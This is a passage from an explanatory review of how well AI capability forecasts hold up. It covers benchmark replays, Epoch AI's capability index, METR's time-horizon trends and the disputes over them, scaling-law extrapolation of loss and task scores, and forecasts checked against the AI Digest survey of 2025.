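The replay was also easier than the real forecasting. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test windows lasted only two months, whereas the real forecasts, made in February 2025, covered eleven months. The real forecasts were also for SWE-Bench Verified, the cybersecurity test Cybench and the machine-learning research test RE-Bench, which all require a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps, while the leaderboard benchmarks mostly consist of questions. An error of 0.095 on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about the error to expect on SWE-Bench Verified a year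 later.

### Larger replays by release date

Luck affects a replay less when it uses thousands of models instead of 38. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, replayed the same six benchmarks using about 5,000 existing model versions and evaluated some 2,000 more. They estimated how good a model can get with a given amount of training compute, once developers have finished adapting it for use, as a boundary that 98 percent of models with that compute should score below.

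They divided the leaderboard models into one period up to June 2024 and three quarterly periods from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next one. They tested it only at amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so the test covered later models but no new model sizes.

They compared four kinds of boundary by how far the share of models below each one was from the intended 98 percent.

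| Boundary | Average error, same period | Average error, next period |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all compute | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| S-curve | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

The separate constants fit the in-sample data best but came third on the next period. The S-curve, which has fewer adjustable numbers than the flexible curve, did best on later models. The differences are small, but they clearly show why a replay is worth running.

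The 2.2-point miss is less impressive than it looks, because a useless boundary of 100 percent for every model would do better. Every model would score at or below that boundary, so it would miss the 98 percent target by exactly 2 points. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore also report the pinball loss, which penalizes boundaries that are too high. With a 98 percent target, the loss is 0.98 times the gap for a model above the boundary and 0.02 times the gap for a model below it. Under the useless boundary, a model that scores 40 percent has a loss of 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012. The S-curve's average loss on the next period was 0.0049, compared with 0.0062 for a constant boundary, so taking compute into account reduced the loss by about a fifth.

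On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the target. On competition mathematics, too many later models scored above the boundary, especially in the first round, because developers were getting better mathematics performance from the same compute. Instruction following showed the same drift to a lesser extent. Averaging across the benchmarks would have hidden the method's failure on mathematics.

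A forecast can be much more accurate if it uses a few of the new model's own results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests this on past results with BenchPress, a method that fills in missing scores in a table of models and benchmarks. For each of 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1, the researchers started with only a table that predated the model's release. They then added one, five or ten of the model's scores and predicted the rest, repeating this with ten random selections of scores. The predictions were within 4.83 points of the true value with five scores revealed, and within 2.57 with ten.

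This is useful to a developer who wants to run fewer tests. It doesn't help predict the scores of a model that nobody has built, because that model has no scores to reveal. BenchPress covers only one step of the two-step method, from capability to score, and leaves out the step from date to capability. All 27 models had more than 20 known scores, so the error may be larger on rarely tested models.

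These replays therefore show which forecasting methods work best over gaps of a few months, within one family of benchmarks or among models that people test often. In that setting, release date predicts frontier scores better than compute does, estimating general capability first and then predicting scores from it helps, and an S-curve predicts better than more flexible curves. The replays provide little evidence about how large the errors become after a year or on a different kind of task.

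### Joining benchmarks into one index

Longer replays need a longer series of results, which single benchmarks rarely provide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score zero, while good and extremely good models both score 100 percent. A benchmark can therefore distinguish between models only for the short time when they score in between.

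Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. The result is a capability index, one number per model that summarises its scores on many benchmarks. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model with C equal to D scores 50 percent.

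The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests those two took. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and scored 50 percent, while model B has taken only a hard one and scored 75 percent. A third model has taken both and scored 88 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 2, the third model's capability is 1.0 unit above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is 1.0 unit harder. Model A's capability equals the easy test's difficulty, and model B's is 0.55 units above the hard test's, so B is 1.55 units more capable than A.

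No values of C, D and α fit real scores exactly, so the researchers chose the values that minimise the squared errors across the whole table, with a small penalty on extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a positive number and divide every slope by it. The researchers therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

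The calculation uses neither dates nor compute, so it does not assume the steady rise seen in its results. Among models that set a record on release, capability grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored 2.65. Extending the trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, an increase over GPT-5 roughly three times as large as the increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

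Ho and colleagues tested this extrapolation with one replay, fitting a line to frontier models released up to the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose a date close to the worst case, because the first reasoning models appeared that month. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and they set every later record in the data. A single replay at a known turning point is a useful stress test, but it can't show how large the error usually is.

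They also ran ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly hides a tenth of the data and predicts it from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. A variant that replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 did about equally well. This check measures how well the index fills gaps in a table, not how well it forecasts, because the hidden scores can be older than the ones used to predict them.

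The researchers also tested whether the index could reveal an acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But when they simulated steady growth, the method reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. In the real data, it found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below their threshold of 2. Given the false-alarm rate, this result alone would not be convincing.

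Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the record score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among earlier non-reasoning models.

The published index values also allow rough replays. Each row below gives the result of fitting a straight line to successive record holders and extending it to a later one.

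| Record holders in the fit | Target | Result | Straight line | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | 130.5 | 130.0 |
| The same, plus LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | 137.0 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro (September 2024 to December 2025) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 160.7 | 155.1 |

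The straight-line forecast in the last row misses by less than 2 points and is much more accurate than persistence. The one in the first row misses by 14 points, equal to a full year of progress at the newer rate, and is barely more accurate than persistence. A replay limited to 2025 and 2026 would have made straight-line forecasts look excellent.

Adding one model, LLaMA-65B, to the start of the first series halves the forecast error. It appeared 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 16 points lower, so including it makes the line much steeper. Epoch AI has a good reason to leave it out, since it considers GPT-4 the first real frontier model in its data. The steeper line did better by accident, but a designer who knew the later results could easily find a reason to prefer it. These replays also use index values from 2026, and later scores may have shifted the values for older models.

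Epoch AI also publishes 90 percent prediction intervals for the next record holder. It refits the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adds the usual scatter of models around the line. For early December 2026, the trend gives a score of 169, with an interval of 165 to 175. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the fitted line, but not for the possibility that the trend is nonlinear or will change. In mid-December 2024, the reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, above the interval around Epoch AI's older line, which was fitted only to ordinary models and had an upper limit of about 139 at that time.

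### How METR measures time horizons

An index value of 160 means little without knowing how other models score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

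The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which file contains a script, and the longest take many hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or the researchers' estimate if nobody had succeeded under the proper conditions. Each of 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried each task about eight times.

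The researchers fitted a separate curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is 50 percent. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an h of 59 minutes and succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1 with natural logarithms, and therefore roughly an 11 percent chance of success on an eight-hour task.

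They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, so the fitted trend is exponential. The time horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95 percent interval from 171 to 249.

Kwa and colleagues tested the trend by extending it back to older models. Their early data covered only models from 2023 onwards, which made the estimates very uncertain. To measure older models, they wrote 66 tasks of under a minute that even GPT-2 could attempt, without looking at how any AI model did on them. The trend from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 191 days, matched the six-year trend to within 11 percent.

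This check is better than in-sample fit because the researchers first saw the recent trend before they had the measurements of the oldest models. However, the six-year line includes the recent models, so the two figures would agree to some extent anyway.

The forecast depends heavily on the period chosen. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 11 with a doubling time of 212 days, 14 with 191 days and 130 with 104 days. A small sample could hardly distinguish between the first two, but the third gives a far higher forecast.

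### Four curves through the same past

All of these figures assume exponential growth. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, asked whether the data support exponential growth over other trajectories. Moss used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. METR's original fit treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, while Moss's allows their difficulty to vary.

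Moss then let ability rise over time in four ways. In the linear version, the time horizon grows exponentially, and in the quadratic version, that growth speeds up. The power-law version allows growth to stay exponential, speed up or slow down, while the saturating version levels off at a ceiling. Moss compared them with a score that estimates how well each version predicts an observation left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about six points, and the versions predicted success rates almost equally accurately.

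| Shape | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95 percent interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

The linear and quadratic versions predict dates ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon, a level that Moss takes from forecasts of when AI will automate coding. Each version's interval also assumes that its own curve has the right shape. A reader who sees only the linear row would put very little probability on 2029, although the quadratic version fits the past just as well.

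Moss's comparison leaves out one observation at a time, so a forecast for an older model can use results from newer ones, which a replay wouldn't allow. Even a replay might not distinguish the four curve shapes, because curves that agree over several years of data would probably still agree over the next few months.

A METR researcher objected that Moss had used only the newer version of the data. METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected most of the shapes to fit the older models badly, and guessed that exponential growth, or a power law slightly faster than that, would fit best over the whole range. The objection is reasonable because a longer record should make it easier to tell a line from a curve.

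Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and their scores differed by at most about three points. The older models did not rule out any of the shapes, but they introduced a visible kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss had considered a line with a break in it but did not fit one, and argued that it was probably better to leave the old models out anyway. The refit answers the objection as stated. It also suggests that comparing smooth curves may be the wrong approach, because an abrupt change in pace could matter more than which curve is chosen.

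The same discussion showed that many of the human times are only estimates. A statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time. The statistician recalled that, in a sample of tasks with both, about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss treated all the times as exact and warns that the intervals are therefore too narrow.

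Moss also claimed that METR greatly overstates the horizon at 80 percent success, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks of the same length raise it. Moss estimated 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15. METR's side replied that its curve already reflects much of this variation, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures success only on tasks of typical difficulty. The two sides did not agree on the size of the gap. Moss calculated that the gap lowers the whole series and changes the forecast dates by only about a year.

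### Whether human time is an even scale

The forecasts above treat each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) test this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's later data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replace the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible rising curve that all the AI models share.

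The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of these lengths are about equally hard for AI models, even though some take people fifteen times as long as others. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

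To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and repeatedly used four fifths of the families to predict the results on the remaining fifth. Both new statistical models had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era.

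This holdout is by task family, not date, so it supports better measurement of existing models but does not test a forecast. Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only to draw the chart, and they state that they do not challenge the exponential growth it shows. They also find that a direct estimate of each AI model's ability, rescaled to minutes, almost exactly reproduces METR's published horizons. The published series may therefore be a good record of ability, even where it is a poor guide to the length of task a model can handle.

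Their result complicates the comparison of curve shapes. Even if the models improve at a constant rate, the horizon can rise quickly through a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, and slow down where difficulty rises steeply with length. A bend in the trend may therefore come from the models or from the task-length scale, and a fit of horizon against date is not enough to determine which.

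The problem gets worse for tasks longer than the existing ones, which take people up to about 30 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 125-year task is about 8,000 times as long as the longest of these, or 13 doublings. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising evenly over that range, and warn that it could become flat or steep again. No replay of METR's data can test this, because nobody has yet given the models tasks that long.

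## Experiments that hold out larger models

Before an expensive training run, developers often forecast its result by fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results of many small models trained in the same way. The experiments in this section hold out larger models, whereas most of the replays described so far held out later ones.

### The loss curve and its floor

These experiments usually forecast loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave a probability of p to the word fragment that came next, its loss on that fragment is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text that it did not train on.

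As compute C grows, loss usually falls along a power law towards a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never perfectly predictable. A is the reducible part of the loss at C = 1, and α determines how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. If α is 0.1, ten times the compute leaves 79 percent of the reducible part.

The forecaster has to estimate all three numbers from small runs, whose loss is still far above the floor. Suppose the true curve is 2.0 + 2.000·C^(−0.100), and the developer has runs at C = 1, 10 and 100. The curve 1.5 + 2.496·C^(−0.076) has a much lower floor but fits those runs almost as well.

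| Compute | Loss, floor of 2.0 | Loss, floor of 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 3.996 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 3.589 | 3.595 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 3.262 | 3.259 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 3.002 | 2.977 | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 2.632 | 2.541 | 0.092 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.399 | 2.233 | 0.166 |

A little noise in the small runs would hide the difference between the two curves, but the gap grows with compute and approaches a limit of 0.5.

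An error in the exponent α causes a similar problem. If a curve is exactly right at the largest of the small runs but its α is wrong by 0.01, its forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2 percent at ten times the compute and 7 percent at a thousand times. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe this as uncertainty that grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. Uncertainty about the floor adds to it.

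A percentage error can make these forecasts look better than they are. At C = 1,000, the curve with the wrong floor misses the true loss by only 0.9 percent. But the loss fell by 0.26 between C = 100 and C = 1,000, so the miss is about a tenth of the improvement the developer wanted to predict. A persistence forecast, which repeats the loss of the largest small run, would miss by about 9 percent.

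In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in real models. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The curves predicted well across about one order of magnitude. But when they fitted several curves to independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data and their estimated floors varied widely.

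This affected the choice between two designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they put the normalization layers that keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range. Post-norm appeared to win at sizes larger than any the researchers had trained when each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they shared one. The researchers preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better near the data, where the curves are most reliable.

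They also found that poor tuning of the small models can hide a scaling law. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, they got no usable curve. With 64, a curve was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so trying too few can make the small models look too weak and distort the slope. A thorough search is practical because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million.

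A more flexible formula can still forecast badly. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, point out that when a formula adds up several power laws, the terms look nearly alike over a narrow range of model sizes. Noise in the small runs can then cause large errors in the forecast.

### Forecasts made before the large run ends

A forecast of a large model's capability is prospective if the developer finalizes it before the model finishes training. Sorting existing models by size and holding out the largest is a historical replay, even if the calculation is the same.

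OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prospective forecast, made shortly after the GPT-4 training run started and without using any partial results. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the forecast was highly accurate. It published the forecast along with the result, so readers have to trust its account of the timing.

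Later forecasts came with more evidence. The Marin team, which develops language models in the open, preregistered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations. According to the model card for marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. The team released the models and the data behind its charts.

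The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied it to models of jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. The researchers fitted a scaling law to 136 combinations of compute and model size, then trained five more models. The predicted losses were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most.

Errors can be much larger than these. In a replay, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger. The root-mean-square error was 0.079 on the logarithm of the loss, or about 8 percent, compared with 0.048 on the runs used to fit the law. The held-out runs differed from those runs in more than model size. Some repeated the same text up to 64 times, and some used amounts of data well outside the fitted range.

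### Why task scores are harder to predict than loss

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It registered these predictions before training ended, using only information from before it began. The formula was another power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. Its logarithm is undefined at zero, so OpenAI needed problems that even the small models sometimes solved. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

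This forecast succeeded using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But it provides no evidence about the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to appear. OpenAI also reports that scores on a test called Hindsight Neglect had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

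Loss is easier to predict than a test score, partly because it averages over a huge number of word fragments and reflects small improvements in each. A score on a 200-question test is much noisier. If a model answers half the questions correctly, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

All-or-nothing marking adds a further difficulty because it makes steady progress on individual steps look like a sudden jump in the score. Suppose a problem requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time solves about 3 percent of such problems. At 80 percent per step it solves about 11 percent, and at 90 percent about 35 percent.

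*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 is right if the other three options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrong if one of them gets 0.40. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every option changes, not only that of the correct one.

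*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, showed no trend or fell as models improved. A forecaster who assumes a smooth curve for a new task will therefore often be wrong, although the count measures in-sample fit and not the size of forecast errors.

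Results on the same task can also differ between experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another, which used fewer answer choices. Some of these differences come from the range of models tested. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models had similar losses, while a study with a wider range of losses showed a trend more clearly.

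Even the text used to measure loss can change which models seem to improve faster. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4, but more slowly when they measured it on program code.

Some decisions, such as which dataset to train on, need only a ranking. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 datasets to find out which data worked best. Ranking the datasets by the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets at one billion parameters about 80 percent of the time. None of eight methods that fit scaling-law curves gave better decisions than this simple comparison for the same compute.

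### Public models sorted by size

Few outside researchers can afford to train a series of models, so many use public ones. Owen (2024) fitted curves of benchmark scores against training compute, using models from several developers. Average scores across many tasks were more predictable than scores on single tasks.

Part of this advantage comes from averaging itself. If a forecaster's errors on 25 tasks were independent and typically 15 points each, the error in the average would typically be 3 points. Real errors are partly shared between tasks, so averaging helps less. A good forecast of the average can also hide a large error on the one task that matters for safety, such as finding weaknesses in software.

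Fitting one curve across developers has another weakness, because some developers get more capability from the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by splitting the forecast in two:

S = θ·log C + ν
score = σ(β·S + c)

S is a measure of capability that the researchers calculate from ordinary benchmarks, and σ is the S-curve used in earlier forecasts. Each family of models has its own θ and ν, but all families share β and c. S can also be a short list of numbers, each with its own β. In 77 models from 21 families, one component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, and three together explained about 97 percent. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

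The researchers then fitted curves without the stronger models. For abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly, they used only models below Llama-2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta. For tasks in which a model works as an agent, they used only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and they report predicting GPT-4's performance precisely.

GPT-4 had been public for more than a year when Ruan and colleagues predicted its performance, so this was a replay. They based the prediction on GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, which were available only after the model was trained, rather than on its compute, which OpenAI keeps secret. The result is good evidence that simple tests can stand in for expensive ones, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast GPT-4's abilities before training. Ruan and colleagues also set up a prospective test by preregistering their fitted curves and promising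 to report how accurately the curves predict the performance of future models.

Later forecasts, including Pimpale and colleagues' two-step methods, built on the same idea. The Marin team combined both kinds of scaling law for Delphi. They used compute to predict the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, then converted that probability into a test score with an S-curve fitted to outside models. They needed outside models for the second step because Delphi's own scores stayed near chance below about 10^21 operations.

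### Scores that start at zero

When every small model scores near zero, the scores barely constrain an S-curve, because a late, steep rise fits them as well as a slow one. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get more information out of small models by giving them hints. One method puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another shows the whole solution with some words masked. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word fragment the weaker model writes.

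The researchers fit one formula to all the scores, with and without hints. In its simplest form it is

score = σ(β₁·C + β₂·H + β₃)

where C is now the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. Suppose β₁ is 2 for each tenfold increase in compute, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is −6. The smallest model then scores 0.2 percent without help, and a model with ten times the compute scores 1.8 percent, a difference that a short test could easily miss. With H = 0.5, they score 5 and 27 percent. The forecaster can estimate the effect of compute from these higher scores, then set H to zero and predict that a model with a thousand times the compute will score 50 percent without help. The full version of the formula also allows for a minimum score and for a ceiling below 100 percent.

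The third method fitted a formula to Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations and used it to predict the 10^23-operation model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 percent. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across the reported model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

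The ordinary S-curve is a weak baseline here. In the most extreme case, the researchers fitted it to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, and it predicted almost 100 percent for the largest, which scored 12 percent. The S-curve missed by 88 points, while the hinted forecast missed by 3. But a persistence forecast, which assumes that scores stay near zero, would have missed by only about 12 points.

This was also a replay, and the researchers chose their formula after seeing how accuracy varied with hints and size across whole families, including the largest models. The forecasts also depended on having several small models at each compute level. Marin's series and the researchers' own extra runs provided three Delphi models at every level except the highest, differing only in the random choices made during training. With only one model per level, the third method's mean error rose from 3.3 points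 to 10.2.

### Using the start of the run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, trained on 144 past training runs to continue a model's accuracy curve. Given the first 20 percent of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves, which are S-curves, were fitted separately for each task and had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true loss at every later point.

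However, the logistic curves did not have the new run's early scores. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the improvement to replacing the formula with a network that learns from past accuracy, and the rest to detailed information about the loss. Their trivial baseline was each task's average accuracy in the training data, which was probably easier to beat than the run's own latest score would have been.

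This network cannot forecast a model's performance before training starts, but it can help a developer decide which run to continue. It picked the better of two runs 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves. Its forecast ranges were meant to contain 80 percent of the results and contained 77.6 percent.

### What changes with a new recipe

All these curves depend on the training data, the model's design and the training method. Zhao and Ren warn in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that new data or a new training method can change both the floor and the slope. In their other paper, the average forecast error was 5.89 percent on Pythia, a public series of models, but 10.22 percent on a second version of the series trained on text without duplicates.

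Forecasts become less accurate as the models change more. Hu and colleagues tested their logistic curves on model families with different data, sizes and, in one case, a different kind of architecture. The errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. A developer's accurate forecasts with one recipe are therefore little evidence that the next forecast will be accurate if the recipe changes.

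Loss also becomes a worse guide to ability when the training data differ. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. But a model trained mostly on program code and one trained mostly on novels could have the same average loss on a mixed text, and we would still expect the first to be better at programming.

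Developers of commercial assistants add further steps after the training that these curves describe. They train the model in following instructions and in safety, which has not been done for the Delphi models, and often add tools and extra computing time for each answer. Even a perfect forecast of the loss could therefore miss gains like the rise in mathematics scores that Zhang, Jin and colleagues found at unchanged compute. A larger training run also cannot show whether accuracy carries over to a product's actual users and tasks.

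## Forecasts recorded before the results were known

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extended their trend lines to January 2026. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the results, which Epoch AI published in its analysis of the survey.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
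|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, which gives a root-mean-square error of 12 points. The same method had an error of 9.5 points in the replay. A persistence forecast would have had an error of 34 points, almost all of it from Cybench. On SWE-Bench Verified, persistence would have missed by 9 points, only 3 more than the trend forecast.

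Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were probably close to a practical ceiling. The many models Epoch AI has run on it have together solved 87 percent of the problems. To match the forecast, a single model would have had to solve every problem that any of them solved. Pimpale and colleagues fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. On Cybench they had the opposite problem. They noted that few people had yet put much effort into eliciting good performance there, so even their high-elicitation curve started from modest scores.

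RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. The forecast of 0.73 assumed low elicitation, because METR had supplied the scores and had not tried hard to improve them. The result of 1.13 is the best score available, so better elicitation may explain part of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro achieved it on only five of the seven tasks, but even if the model had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast.

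The trend line was slightly more accurate than the survey median on two benchmarks and much less accurate on the third. These results don't cleanly compare a formula with human judgment. The trend forecasts were made slightly later, but the formula used only release dates, Elo ratings and benchmark scores, mostly from older kinds of models. Many respondents knew that OpenAI had just announced o3, a reasoning model with much higher scores, and could allow for it. Respondents were also predicting the best RE-Bench score, not the score under light elicitation.

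### The rest of the survey

Respondents also predicted results on two other benchmarks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The FrontierMath forecast was this close partly because two errors offset each other. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30 percent too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 percent too high.

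Some respondents gave 80 percent intervals, ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81 percent of these intervals contained the result, very close to the ideal 80 percent. For AI companies' revenue, only 58 percent did.

The revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is their current rate of income scaled up to a year. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey form gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which Epoch AI now puts at $6.4 billion with hindsight. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so a correct starting figure would have brought them to $19.2 billion at most. The old figure therefore explains no more than about a fifth of the miss. The main reason for the miss is that revenue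 grew by a factor of 4.8, much faster than respondents expected.

But respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

The last group of questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a median probability of 60 percent that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

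Three questions are too few to show that the respondents lacked skill. On a fourth, they had given a 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but the question was cancelled when the company dropped that category in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category and left the rating unchanged, the group's average score would have been 0.23, better than if it had forecast 50 percent on every question. If OpenAI had raised the rating, the average would have been 0.28, which is worse than 50 percent forecasts would have scored.

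Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less accurately than benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That seems right for revenue, where the record was short and patchy. It also means that accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence of accuracy on the real-world effects that make benchmarks interesting.

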